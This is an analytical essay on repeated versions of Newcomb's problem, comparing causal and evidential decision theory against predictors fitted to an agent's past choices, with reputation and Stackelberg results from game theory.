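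A predictor that relied on backward induction would predict people's choices poorly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. If people treat a repeated Newcomb's problem the same way, predictions based on their incentives would often be wrong, and predictions based on their past choices would be more accurate. But when the predictions depend on the agent's record, the agent has a reason to influence that record.

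Even a suspicion that the predictor is mechanical can be enough. Suppose the agent gives probability ε to facing the copying rule and otherwise expects a predictor that reasons from incentives. In the second-to-last round, one-boxing fills the final box only if the predictor copies, so it is worth εM to an agent that doesn't discount, and it costs K. It pays when

ε > r

With the standard prizes, a suspicion of more than one in a thousand will do. With prizes of $10 and $5, the agent has to think that the predictor is more likely than not to be copying. If a predictor that reasons from incentives knows about the agent's doubt, it will expect one-boxing in the second-to-last round and fill the box. The induction then stops there, before it reaches the earlier rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result of this kind for the prisoner's dilemma, which Kreps and colleagues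 proved in 1982. If a player thinks that the other may be playing tit for tat, there are equilibria in which both defect only near the end. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing its own.)

### An uncertain end

Often the agent won't know which round is the last. Suppose that after each round, another follows with probability s. A box in the next round is then worth s times as much to the agent as it would be if that round were certain to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that treating such a number as a probability of continuing or as a discount on later payoffs makes little mathematical difference. In the conditions for copying and for the exponential average, sγ replaces γ.

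An agent that values all rounds equally may therefore behave as if it were impatient. Suppose each round has a 1% chance of being the last, the predictor uses an exponential average with α = 0.01, and the prizes are $10 and $5. The agent's effective discount factor is 0.99, just below the one-boxing threshold of 0.9901, so it takes both boxes. If the chance of stopping were 0.5%, it would take only one box.

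For a predictor that reasons from incentives, an uncertain end matters for another reason. Backward induction needs a last round to start from, and here no round is certain to be the last. Two-boxing throughout is still a consistent outcome: if the predictor will leave every later box empty regardless, the agent has no reason to take one box, and the forecasts come true. But other outcomes are consistent too. Suppose the predictor expects one-boxing as long as the agent has always taken one box, and two-boxing for good after a single lapse. A lapse then gains K at once and replaces M with K in every later round. Keeping to one box pays when

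γM / (1−γ) > K / (1−γ)

which is again γ > r, with γ now including the chance that the run stops. The predictor is right in both cases, once because the agent always takes one box and once because it always takes two. An uncertain end makes one-boxing possible against such a predictor but doesn't guarantee it. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that there are equilibria with any proportion of mutual cooperation from none to all.

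Spohn reports another suggestion, from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, to make the continuation of the game depend on past cooperation. In the simplest Newcomb version, taking both boxes ends the run. If there is no limit on the number of rounds and the predictor expects one-boxing, the agent compares K now with a full box in every later round, and takes one box when γ > r/(1+r). For r = 0.5 this threshold is one third, lower than the one half for copying, because the two-boxer also loses the later $5 prizes. The suggestion doesn't help if the limit is known and the predictor reasons from incentives. The agent will take both boxes in the last permitted round and get only $5, because the predictor will have left the other box empty. One round earlier, it can take $5 now or give that up for $5 later, and with any discounting it does better to take the money now.

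The end may never be uncertain in the required sense. If the probability of continuing is constant, the game has some chance of reaching any finite number of rounds, however large. Spohn finds this implausible for people, who can be sure that they will play at most, say, a million times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Kavka and Carroll with observing that backward induction applies again if all the players know an upper bound on the number of rounds. Its example is a shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives for less than a thousand years, so he and a customer can be certain that they will make fewer than 10^12 transactions. Both would defect if they ever reached the bound, and the argument runs back from that point. The encyclopedia objects that players who know every continuation probability from the start must also know the exact round at which it drops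 to zero, which the shopkeeper and customer would not know.

A mechanical predictor makes the agent much less sensitive to such a bound. Suppose the chance that another round follows round t is 1 − t/1000, so that no run goes past round 1,000, and suppose the agent values all rounds equally. Against the copying rule, the agent takes one box as long as that chance exceeds r. It therefore takes one box through round 499 with prizes of $10 and $5, and through round 998 with the standard prizes. The low chance of another round near the end of the run doesn't affect its earlier choices. Against a predictor that reasons from incentives and knows the same probabilities, the agent takes both boxes from round 1.

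## What remains of the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory

The thresholds in the previous section are for a causal decision theorist. An evidential decision theorist in the same rounds can gain the same later boxes, but it also treats its choice as evidence about what is in the current box. The strength of that evidence depends on what the agent knows about its own past choices.

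### When the agent knows its record

In the ten-round example with the exponential average, α = 0.2 and proportional filling, the agent has taken both boxes three times and then one box four times by round 8. If it remembers this and knows the fitting rule, it can calculate that the forecast is 0.70. The program has already made a random draw to fill the box with that probability. The draw is independent of the agent's next choice, so the chance of a full box is 0.70 whichever option the agent takes. For round 8 alone, EDT therefore values one box at $700,000 and both at $701,000, as CDT does.

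Given the record of past choices, the present choice provides no further evidence about the present prediction. MacDermott and colleagues call a problem Newcomblike if an action is evidence about the world beyond its causal effects. By that definition, the repeated problem with a remembered record is not Newcomblike, however often the predictions match the choices. They also discuss a variant with two transparent boxes. An agent that faces the copying rule and remembers its last choice is in nearly the same position, because it knows what is in the box without looking.

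Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extended both theories from single choices to sequences. Their agent alternates between acting and observing until a fixed last round. The environment has a hidden state s, which the agent can't see and which may influence both its actions and its observations. With h for the history so far, a for the next action and e for the next observation, the two theories predict e as follows:

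EDT: P(e | h, a) = Σ P(s | h, a) × P(e | s, h, a)

CDT: P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a)

Each sum runs over the possible hidden states s. The formulas differ only in whether the action counts as evidence about s. If the action provides no evidence about the box beyond what the history provides, P(s | h, a) equals P(s | h), and the two theories agree on the value of every option. They then have the same thresholds for one-boxing, and both recommend taking two boxes in a known last round.

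The sequential form of CDT counts effects on future predictions. In one example, an agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract under which it will owe $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if the predictor hasn't made its forecast yet, because the contract makes one-boxing the better choice and so leads the predictor to fill the box. An evidential agent doesn't sign because it expects to take one box anyway. With a history-fitted predictor, a causal agent can get the same kind of influence at a cost of K per round.

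Everitt and colleagues found one natural way to extend CDT but two ways to extend EDT. The formula above describes an action-evidential agent, which treats only its next action as evidence. A policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan for the remaining rounds as evidence, including what it would do in situations that never come up. CDT does not split this way because intervening on a later action gives no information about earlier events.

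A policy-evidential agent can disagree with the other two even if it knows its record. Suppose there are two rounds, the prizes are $10 and $5, and the agent doesn't discount. A coin toss decides whether the round 1 box is full, and the program fills the round 2 box by copying the agent's round 1 choice. The agent will take both boxes in round 2 under all three theories. It also believes it has a habit of repeating a choice 90% of the time after finding a full box and switching 90% of the time after finding an empty one.

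For the policy-evidential agent, the plan to take both boxes in round 2 is evidence about the first coin toss. If the agent takes one box in round 1, the plan means switching, which suggests that the first box was empty, so the agent puts the chance that the box was full at 10%. If it takes both in round 1, the plan means repeating that choice, and the chance rises to 90%. The agent therefore values one-boxing in round 1 at $1 + $15 = $16 and two-boxing at $14 + $5 = $19, and takes both boxes. The other two agents put the chance at 50% either way, so they value one-boxing at $20 and two-boxing at $15, and take one box. The policy-evidential verdict looks doubtful here, since the plan came from a calculation rather than the habit and is therefore weak evidence about the coin.

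### When one choice is evidence about the next

Even when the agent's record is known, taking one box today may be evidence that the agent will do so again tomorrow. If an evidential agent treats its later choices as events to predict, it will evaluate today's choice by also counting what it expects to find in later opaque boxes and the K it expects to give up each time it takes only one box.

Against an exponential average with no last round, positive correlations of this kind don't change which option is better. Let I be the discounted influence of a single choice, αγ/(1 − γ(1−α)). One-boxing in any round is worth MI − K at the time, whatever the agent does in the other rounds. Let c(j) be the increase in the probability of one-boxing j rounds from now if the agent takes one box today. The EDT advantage of one-boxing today is

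(MI − K) × (1 + γc(1) + γ²c(2) + …)

while the CDT advantage is MI − K. If no c(j) is negative, the second factor is at least 1, so both advantages have the same sign.

For example, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.01 and c(j) = 0.9^j, the second factor is 5.26. With the standard prizes, CDT favours one box by about $81,600 and EDT by about $429,000. With prizes of $10 and $5, CDT favours both boxes by $4.17 and EDT by $21.97. The correlation strengthens the evidential agent's preference but doesn't reverse it.

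This result depends on every choice having the same value, which isn't the case in runs with a known end or under the whole-record frequency rule. Suppose two rounds remain against the copying rule, the prizes are $10 and $6, and the agent doesn't discount. One-boxing now costs $6 and puts $10 in the opaque box in the last round, so CDT favours it by $4. One-boxing in the last round costs $6 and gains nothing. If one-boxing now makes the agent 90 percentage points likelier to one-box in the last round, EDT also counts an expected loss of $5.40 there and favours taking both boxes now by $1.40, which reverses the usual disagreement between the two theories.

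The evidential agent reaches that verdict only if it expects to act from habit in the last round instead of working out that two boxes pay more. The agents that Everitt and colleagues define don't expect this, because they plan each later action as carefully as the present one. Spohn objects more generally to assigning probabilities to actions one is still deliberating about. Richard Jeffrey, who introduced EDT, replied that people can predict their own behaviour about as well as they can predict other events. For a trained program, an engineer can measure how today's choice correlates with later ones. If a training update makes today's choice affect later ones, the link is causal and CDT takes it into account too.

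### When the record is hidden

Suppose the agent can't see its record and cares only about the current round, so γ = 0. Its past choices came from a stable habit of taking one box with a fixed probability x. The program has data on so many rounds that its forecast is practically equal to x, and it fills the box with that probability. The agent thinks x is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability.

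Taking one box is evidence that x is 0.9. Given one-boxing, the probability of x = 0.9 is 0.9, and the chance of a full box is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Given two-boxing, it is 0.18. The two theories now give different advice again:

| | EDT: one box | EDT: both | CDT: one box | CDT: both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000,000 and $1,000 | $820,000 | $181,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| $10 and $5 | $8.20 | $6.80 | $5.00 | $10.00 |

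If the agent instead learned from its record that the forecast was 0.9, both theories would favour two boxes, by $1,000 or by $5.

In general, if the agent's estimate of x has mean m and variance v, the evidential difference between the two options is

v / (m(1−m))

and EDT favours one box if this exceeds r. With m = 0.5 and the standard prizes, the agent needs to be only slightly unsure of its own habit, with a standard deviation above 1.6 percentage points. With r = 0.5 the standard deviation has to exceed 35 points.

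Partial memory reduces the evidential difference without removing it. Suppose the agent initially considers all values of x equally likely and remembers n past choices from a much longer record. The difference is then 1/(n+3). With the standard prizes, EDT recommends taking one box if the agent remembers fewer than 997 choices. With r = 0.5, EDT recommends taking both boxes even if the agent remembers nothing, because the difference is even then only 1/3.

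The theories can also disagree when the agent cares about later rounds. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.01 and prizes of $10 and $5, the current choice affects later boxes too little to justify one-boxing, so a causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it knows its record. An evidential agent also takes both if it knows its record, but takes only one if it has no record and is as unsure of its habit as in the table.

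An agent that could read x from its own code would lose this evidence, just as one that remembered its choices would. The philosopher Ellery Eells thought that introspection has the same effect on people. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes his claim that EDT gives correct advice to anyone who monitors their own deliberation properly, for example by knowing what they believe and want. Eells took two-boxing to be the correct advice in Newcomb's problem. It is hard to establish whether people know themselves this well, but a programmer can check whether a program's inputs include its own record.

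An evidential agent may prefer not to see the record, because knowing it changes the agent's choice. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of the single round in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. A causal agent is indifferent to looking, because it will take both boxes regardless. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look, because they would take both boxes if they knew the contents. In the example with γ = 0 and the standard prizes, an agent that reads its record will take both boxes. An action-evidential agent values reading at $501,000 and staying ignorant and taking one box at $820,000, so it would pay up to $319,000 not to read. A policy-evidential agent also counts its plan to take both boxes as bad news about x, so it values reading at only $181,000 and would pay up to $639,000 to avoid it.

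The example assumes that the agent's past choices came from habit rather than this calculation. An agent that made the same calculation in every round would always take one box. If it knew this about itself, it would know that x is 1, and its choice would provide no further evidence. EDT would then favour taking both boxes, which contradicts the assumption that the agent always takes one.

### When the agent doesn't know whether its choice matters

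*The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) shows that CDT can undermine its own advice too. The predictor either has already filled the box according to its forecast, as in the standard problem, or will wait for the agent to choose and then fill the box only if the agent takes only that box. It does each about half the time. A second predictor, the Metapredictor, has an excellent record of forecasting both the first predictor and the agent. It tells the agent that either the agent will take both boxes and the first predictor will move afterwards, or the agent will take one box and the first predictor has already moved.

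An evidential agent takes one box and expects the million. A causal agent that expects to take both boxes should think that the predictor has not yet moved, in which case one-boxing would cause the box to be filled. If it then expects to take one box, it should think that the predictor has already moved, in which case taking both gains $1,000. Bostrom describes the agent switching endlessly between the two choices.

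How soon the agent turns back depends on r. Let c be its probability that it will take one box. If it trusts Metapredictor completely, c is also its probability that the predictor has already moved. One-boxing then has a causal benefit of (1−c)M and a cost of K, so it pays while

c < 1 − r

With the standard prizes, the agent has reason to take one box until it is 99.9% sure that it will do so. With prizes of $10 and $5, the turning point is 50%. At the turning point, the options are equally good according to CDT.

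A history-fitted predictor can produce the same difficulty. Suppose the program copies the last choice until the agent has taken one box a hundred times, and then fills every later box without updating. An agent that has lost the record of its choices but knows that its habits are steady can use its own inclination as evidence of whether the program is still updating. If the agent leans towards one box, the program has probably stopped updating, and one-boxing would achieve nothing. If the agent leans towards both, the program is probably still copying, and one-boxing would fill the next box. The game with 20 practice rounds and one paid round doesn't have this problem because, although the player also doesn't know whether the choice will affect a box, the odds are 20 to 1 whatever the player is inclined to do.

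### Whether the single round contains a hidden series

Schmidt-Petri uses the ambiguity he sees in Nozick's description to explain why people disagree about the original problem. People who imagine one encounter find two-boxing obvious, and people who imagine an indefinite series find one-boxing obvious. He thinks each group is right about the case it imagines.

His argument relies on *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979). Lewis imagines two prisoners who can each take a visible $1,000. Each also gets a million if, and only if, the other leaves the thousand. If the prisoners are alike enough, each one's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. Lewis thinks a "prediction" could even come after the choice, as long as nothing the agent does now can affect whether it gets the million. In a repeated problem with a predictor trained on the agent's past choices, the agent's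 current choice can't affect this round's million, but it can affect the next round's. A two-boxer such as Lewis can therefore take one box in the series without giving up any principle.

Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argues that the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma holds only for some versions of Newcomb's problem. In those versions, the predictor and the chooser both prefer a correct prediction of one-boxing to a correct prediction of two-boxing. A program designed only for accuracy has no such preference, so results about repeated prisoner's dilemmas don't automatically apply to it.

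The usual wording of the problem gives some support to Schmidt-Petri's account as an explanation of people's intuitions. MacDermott and colleagues introduce the predictor as one that has been right in 99% of previous cases, which suggests a series of choices. But professional philosophers know that the problem concerns a single choice, and they still disagree. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. The evidential argument for one-boxing also doesn't depend on later rounds. Schmidt-Petri could reply that intuitions formed in repeated dealings persist even when people know that they will choose only once, but we can't tell from the survey whether they do.

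Schmidt-Petri also expects the two players to behave alike because their situations are symmetrical. Roy Sorensen, who wrote about the iterated versions of both problems in 1985, called a similar idea the "mirror principle": two rational agents with the same evidence and preferences will make the same choice, unless they choose at random. Lawrence Davis had argued in 1977 that rational prisoners should cooperate even in a single game, since they will either both cooperate or both defect. Spohn accepts the principle but thinks it is incomplete, because it doesn't determine which choice the two will make. If both reason as standard game theory recommends, both will defect. The principle doesn't apply to a history-fitted predictor, because the program has no preferences.

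### One-boxing as a rational commitment

Spohn thinks it is a scandal that theories of rationality can't justify cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length. In *Strategic Rationality* he reviews the usual defences of cooperation and finds them inadequate. Evolutionary models show that cooperative populations can flourish, but they don't address what an individual has reason to do. An authority that punishes defectors changes the payoffs, so the players no longer face the dilemma. Theorems about endlessly repeated games don't apply, because the players know that their game will end. Cooperation can also start because one player makes a mistake or pretends to be irrational, but Spohn wants a defence that works for fully rational players.

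Spohn's own proposal starts from a change in the agent's perspective. Before a series of rounds begins, an agent can believe that its later choices will match the later predictions. When a round arrives, it has to treat that round's prediction as independent of what it does. Spohn calls this a trap and thinks that an agent who sees it should change how it values the options, so that in later rounds it values one-boxing as highly as it would if the expected correlation counted. With a 99% predictor and the standard prizes, one-boxing would then be worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but Spohn's agent reaches them by changing its values while still following CDT.

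Spohn's proposal is open to the objection he raises against the punishing authority, since it too changes the payoffs. His answer was that the change comes from the agent's own insight, not from outside. That answer doesn't work for a program whose reward is a number supplied by the environment, because the program can't revalue the reward, and an engineer who revalued it would be giving the program a different problem. A causal agent facing a copying rule doesn't need the proposal anyway, since it already has an ordinary reason to take one box in every round but the last.

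Some people suggested to Spohn that the same reasoning might apply to a single round, but at the time he found the causal independence of the prediction hard to get around. By the time of *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he had come to think that a causal decision theorist should take one box even in a single round. He treats the agent's decision and its action as separate nodes in the causal graph. Eells had drawn such a graph, in which an unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the action. Two-boxing is rational in that graph because an agent who knows its own decision learns nothing more about the unknown factor by acting. Spohn suggests that the decision may instead cause both the action and the prediction. If so, deciding to take one box causes the opaque box to be full, and CDT recommends that decision.

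For this to work, the agent must have decided before the predictor made its forecast, although in the usual story it starts deliberating only when it faces the boxes. Spohn replies that the agent may then discover it was committed to one-boxing all along, just as people have beliefs they have never thought about. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. He suggests that the predictor would learn of the commitment by observing the agent's "consistent and continuous rationality". Such a predictor is close to one fitted to the agent's past behaviour, so his defence of one-boxing in a single round relies on earlier conduct having influenced the forecast.

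For Spohn, commitment includes refusing to reconsider. In the ten-round game against a copying rule, an agent committed to one-boxing throughout ends up $1,000 behind an agent that takes both boxes only in the last round, because the rule can't respond to a plan before the agent carries it out. The commitment is worth the $1,000 only if the predictor can detect it in some other way, for example by reading the agent's policy.

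### Whether an agent could learn which theory applies

Philosophers mostly give the agent a finished description of the problem and ask what it should do. A researcher in learning theory, writing on a discussion forum, objects that this leaves out how the agent could have learned the description. An agent needs a probability distribution to apply EDT and a causal graph to apply CDT, and it can acquire either only from evidence. The simplest way to supply that evidence is to repeat the problem. The researcher also argues that the division into causal and evidential agents fits learners badly. A program that infers causes from correlations may conclude that taking one box causes the box to be full, and so take one box for what look like causal reasons. If all such learners count as following EDT, it isn't clear what kind of learner would follow CDT.

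Everitt and colleagues show that from any model with a hidden state, one can build another with nothing hidden that gives the same probabilities for every action and observation. EDT gives the same advice in both models. CDT may not, because in the model with nothing hidden it agrees with action-evidential EDT, so in Newcomb's problem CDT would take one box. An agent that has seen only its own actions and observations can't tell from their frequencies which model is right. Aryal and colleagues hold that both theories get the causal structure of Newcomb's problem wrong.

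If the predictor is fitted to past choices, a learner can discover the causal graph that a causal decision theorist would use. Suppose the program copies the agent's last choice, and the agent repeats its last choice 90% of the time. The box then matches the current choice in 90% of rounds, and a learner that ignores the order of events may infer that the current choice determines what is in the box. A learner that also tracks its previous choice will find that the previous choice predicts the box perfectly and the current one adds nothing. If it chooses at random for a while, the match with the current choice falls to 50%, while the match with the previous one stays at 100%. This experiment works because the program responds to recorded actions. If the predictor read the agent's policy instead, switching to random choices would change the forecasts themselves.

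Even if learning a predictor's reliability takes repeated rounds, the agent may then face the predictor for the last time, and the repetition doesn't settle what to do in that round. If the agent learned the reliability by watching other people, it can be confident that the predictor is 99% accurate without knowing the forecast of its own choice, and CDT and EDT disagree as before. If it learned from its own remembered rounds against a predictor fitted to its history, it also knows the forecast, and both theories recommend taking both boxes.

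### Repetition inside a single round

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) connects the two problems in another way, by arguing that even a game played once is iterated. On this view, an agent thinking about a decision compares it with similar decisions that are simple enough to work through, including the same game played by agents with less time to think. A chess player, for example, imagines moving a bishop, sees that the imagined game ends in a loss, and leaves the bishop where it is. The real move depends on the imagined game much as a later round depends on an earlier one. Agents that see their situation this way could play tit for tat in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

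The essay presents this "logical time" as an informal aid to intuition and warns readers not to take it too seriously. It also points out that repetition allows bad outcomes as well as good ones, so calling a game iterated doesn't guarantee cooperation. Newcomb's problem adds a further difficulty, because a causal agent has a reason to take one box in an earlier round only if the contents of a later box depend on that choice. Imagined rounds may have shaped the prediction, but if no box's contents depend on the real choice, the agent is in the same position as one in a known last round.

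In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) make the repetition explicit by supposing that two AI agents can watch a simulation of themselves playing the game before they play it for real. One simulation isn't enough to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The simulated agents have no simulation to watch, so agents that see one know that they are real and that their choice can't influence the other player, and they defect.

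In the recursive version, the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. To prevent an endless chain, each attempt to start a simulation fails with a small probability, such as 1%. An agent that has watched several simulations may be real or part of a simulation that others are watching. Payoffs depend only on the real game, but a simulated agent's choice can influence what the real agents do. Kovarik and colleagues proved that this set-up is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, with p, the probability of running another simulation, acting as the discount factor.

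Their theorem is about games between players, but a similar calculation works for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor at each level fills the box by copying the choice in the simulation directly below. An agent about to choose is real with probability 1−p, and taking one box then costs it K. With probability p(1−p) it is exactly one level below reality, and taking one box then puts M in the real box. At greater depths its choice has no direct effect on the real box. One-boxing therefore pays when p(1−p)M > (1−p)K, which is

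p > r

This is the condition for the copying rule in a repeated problem, with p in place of γ. A causal agent can satisfy it even though only one real round takes place.

Kovarik and colleagues stress that an agent can cooperate in this way without siding with the one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, because its choice may influence the real outcome through what others observe. But the agent must be unable to tell whether it is real, and they consider the objection that a capable agent might find an experiment that reveals the simulation. An agent that learned it was real would take both boxes under CDT. It would also take both under EDT if it had watched the simulation that determined what was in its box, because it would already know the contents.

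## Who adapts to whom, and how an agent can exploit the predictor

The predictor revises its forecasts as the agent makes new choices. If the agent also learns, it revises its policy as it finds out which choices lead to full boxes. The outcome depends largely on which of them adapts to the other.

Economists model this as a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy. The other, the follower, sees the commitment and makes its best response. The leader therefore chooses the commitment that will bring about the most favourable response, rather than the strategy that would be best against the follower's present behaviour.

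To put Newcomb's problem in this form, suppose the predictor scores 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. If the predictor leads, the agent takes both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the predictor does best by leaving it empty, and the agent gets K. If the agent leads and commits to taking only the opaque box, the predictor does best by filling it, and the agent gets M.

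A history-fitted predictor moves first within each round, filling the box before the agent chooses. But over many rounds it is the follower, because its later forecasts respond to the agent's behaviour. The agent can use its position as leader only if it is patient enough to give up K now to influence those forecasts.

### How often each side updates

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker that trains a model on data from people who want a favourable result from it. The paper shows that the relative speed at which the two sides adapt can determine which one leads. If a company leaves a spam filter in place for months, spammers write emails that get past it. If the company retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, most of the spammers' clicks that week depend on the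 retrained filter, so they do best with emails that make the retrained filter most lenient. Ride-hailing drivers have done something similar by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and logging back on.

The theorem divides time into epochs. In each epoch, the slower side updates once, and then the faster side updates a fixed number of times. The larger this number is, the closer the faster side gets to its best response before the slower side moves again. Over many epochs, average losses approach those of the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads.

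This requires that best responses and equilibria be unique, and that small changes in behaviour cause only small changes in the losses. The people must also be no-regret learners, meaning that their average loss approaches that of the best fixed action. If they are the slower side, their updates must depend continuously on what has happened so far, and the model must converge to its best response between their updates. If the decision-maker is the slower side, its loss as leader must be convex, so that gradual improvement doesn't stop short of the minimum. In their simulations, Zrnic and colleagues gave the faster side 100 or 200 updates for each update by the slower side.

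A predictor that minimises squared error and fills the box in proportion to its forecast fits these assumptions about payoffs. Let x be the probability with which the agent takes one box, and p the forecast. The best forecast is p = x, and the agent's average reward is

Mp + K(1 − x)

If the predictor refits much faster than the agent learns, p matches x before the agent changes its policy again. The agent's reward is then Mx + K(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1. If the predictor refits much more slowly, the agent learns while p stays fixed. Its reward is then highest at x = 0 whatever p is, so it learns to two-box, and the predictor later learns to forecast this. The forecasts end up perfectly accurate in both cases, but the agent gets M per round in the first and K in the second.

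At intermediate speeds, the outcome depends on how long the agent tries a policy before judging it. Suppose the predictor uses an exponential average, the prizes are $10 and $5, and an agent that has always taken both boxes tries one-boxing for N rounds and compares its average reward with K. With α = 0.2, one-boxing looks better on average if the trial lasts at least 9 rounds. With α = 0.01, the trial must last at least 160 rounds, and an agent that runs shorter trials will usually conclude that two-boxing pays more. With the standard prizes, one-boxing looks better on average after only two rounds at either update rate, though at α = 0.01 the agent would rarely see a full box in so short a trial.

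### A reputation for one-boxing

A mechanical predictor follows the agent because its fitting rule makes it. A predictor that reasons about the agent's incentives may also follow if it is slightly unsure what kind of agent it faces. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) gives the standard result. One long-lived player faces a sequence of opponents who each play once and can see all previous play. The opponents assign positive probability to the long-lived player being a committed type, which always takes the action the long-lived player would most like to commit to. In every Nash equilibrium, the long-lived player's payoff then has a lower bound that approaches the payoff from that commitment as the discount factor approaches 1.

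Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, gives a short proof, which carries over to Newcomb's problem. Each round has a new predictor that wants only to be right, so it fills the box if it thinks one-boxing at least as likely as two-boxing. Let μ be the initial probability that the agent is a committed one-boxer. Whenever the agent takes one box, Bayes' rule divides the current probability of the committed type by the probability that the predictor gave to one-boxing. If the predictor left the box empty, it gave one-boxing less than one half, so the probability of the committed type more than doubles. It can't exceed 1, so an agent that always takes one box finds fewer than

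log(1/μ) / log 2

empty boxes, however long the game lasts.

With μ = 0.001 there are at most nine. In the worst case they all come first, so the agent's discounted average reward is at least γ⁹M. With the standard prizes, this bound is about $914,000 per round when γ = 0.99 and $387,000 when γ = 0.9, compared with $1,000 if both sides expect two-boxing forever. With prizes of $10 and $5, the bound is $9.14 when γ = 0.99. When γ = 0.9 it is $3.87, less than the $5 the agent can get in any round by taking both boxes.

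The prior probability μ can be tiny but must be greater than zero. Reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the maximum number of empty boxes only from 9 to 19. For any fixed discount factor, though, the guarantee disappears as μ approaches zero. The agent only needs the predictors to expect one-boxing, and a long record of one-boxing leads them to expect it even if they aren't convinced that the agent is the committed type.

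The bound doesn't mean the agent always takes one box in equilibrium, since another strategy may pay more. Wolitzky also covers a later extension by Fudenberg and Levine in which the committed type may randomise. If the predictors think the agent might be a type that takes one box 51% of the time, a sufficiently patient agent can secure nearly M + 0.49K by imitating that type.

Suppose the program sometimes records a choice wrongly, so that no single entry is conclusive. After a long run of one-boxing, one entry for two-boxing hardly affects the forecast, so the agent has a reason to take both boxes now and then. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that under conditions of this kind, an agent that does this eventually loses its reputation for one-boxing. Its payoff can therefore be high when averaged from the start of the game, even though the predictors eventually learn that it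 isn't committed to one-boxing.

### Short and fading records

These results assume that every predictor sees the whole record. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei 2022), each buyer sees only how often a seller took each action in the last L periods, not the order, and doesn't know how long the game has lasted. A patient seller can still secure approximately its commitment payoff, even if L is 1. Pei proves that it is never optimal for a seller to use up a good reputation and later rebuild it. A clean record is therefore strong evidence of good behaviour in the current period.

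Newcomb's problem narrowly fails one of Pei's conditions, that high effort costs the seller less when the buyer trusts them. One-boxing costs K whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the condition fails for a program that simply adds up its reward. For a person, an extra $1,000 probably matters less on top of a million, so one-boxing costs less when the box is full, and the condition holds.

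A longer record can make behaviour worse. Suppose buyers expect the seller to shirk once every L periods. A buyer who sees that the seller shirked once in the last L periods knows it isn't the committed type, but still trusts it because the chance that it will shirk now seems to be only about 1/L. The seller can then shirk once every L periods without being punished. The Newcomb counterpart would be an agent that takes both boxes once every ten rounds and always finds the opaque box full, even though the predictor is right 90% of the time.

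Reputation can fail completely if predictors learn mainly from each other. In *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei 2020), each buyer sees a limited part of the seller's record and all the earlier buyers' choices. In some equilibria, the seller does no better than in the worst equilibrium of a single round, however patient it is. A patient seller is willing to work for even a small chance of gaining trust, so in these equilibria buyers respond more weakly the more patient the seller is. Trust then builds so slowly that patience doesn't help. The corresponding predictors would see the agent's last few choices and whether earlier predictors filled their boxes, and could keep leaving the box empty for a very long time.

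*Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games* (Sperisen, 2015) studies records that fade at random, as word of mouth does. A player sees what happened k rounds ago with probability λ^k, where λ is between 0 and 1. A choice can also affect a later round indirectly, if someone sees it and someone else then sees how that person responded. The probability that any such chain links a choice to the round k later is at most 2^(k−1) × λ^k. The long-lived player always takes the dominant action if its immediate gain is greater than the discounted value of all these links.

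In Newcomb's problem the dominant action is two-boxing, which gains K, and rewards range from 0 to M + K. Putting these numbers into Sperisen's condition, the agent takes both boxes in every round if

λ < r / (γ(1 + 3r))

For γ = 0.99 and prizes of $10 and $5, the limit is about 0.20, at which a choice reaches an average of about 0.25 later predictors. With the standard prizes, the limit is about 0.001, so almost any word of mouth exceeds it. Above the limit, this result no longer applies, and the agent may or may not take one box. The influence of a choice also fades in an exponential average, but a low update rate only delays that influence, while a low λ means that most choices never reach any predictor.

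### One-boxing half the time

So far the agent has led by committing to one box, but it may have a better commitment. Suppose the program fills the box whenever the agent has taken one box at least as often as both. An agent that alternates, starting with one box, never lets the count of one-boxing fall behind. It always finds the box full, and collects K every second round. Its average reward is

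M + K/2

which is more than the M that a steady one-boxer gets. The program forecasts one-boxing every time and is right in only half the rounds. With proportional filling, alternating brings the forecast to about one half and the average reward to (M + K)/2, so steady one-boxing is better whenever M is larger than K.

The table gives long-run average rewards for prizes of $10 and $5.

| Agent's behaviour | Reward, one-half rule | Reward, proportional filling | Correct forecasts, one-half rule |
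| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always one box | $10.00 | $10.00 | 100% |
| Alternates | $12.50 | $7.50 | 50% |
| Always both | $5.00 | $5.00 | 100% |

With the standard prizes alternating earns $1,000,500 per round instead of $1,000,000, a gain of only 0.05%.

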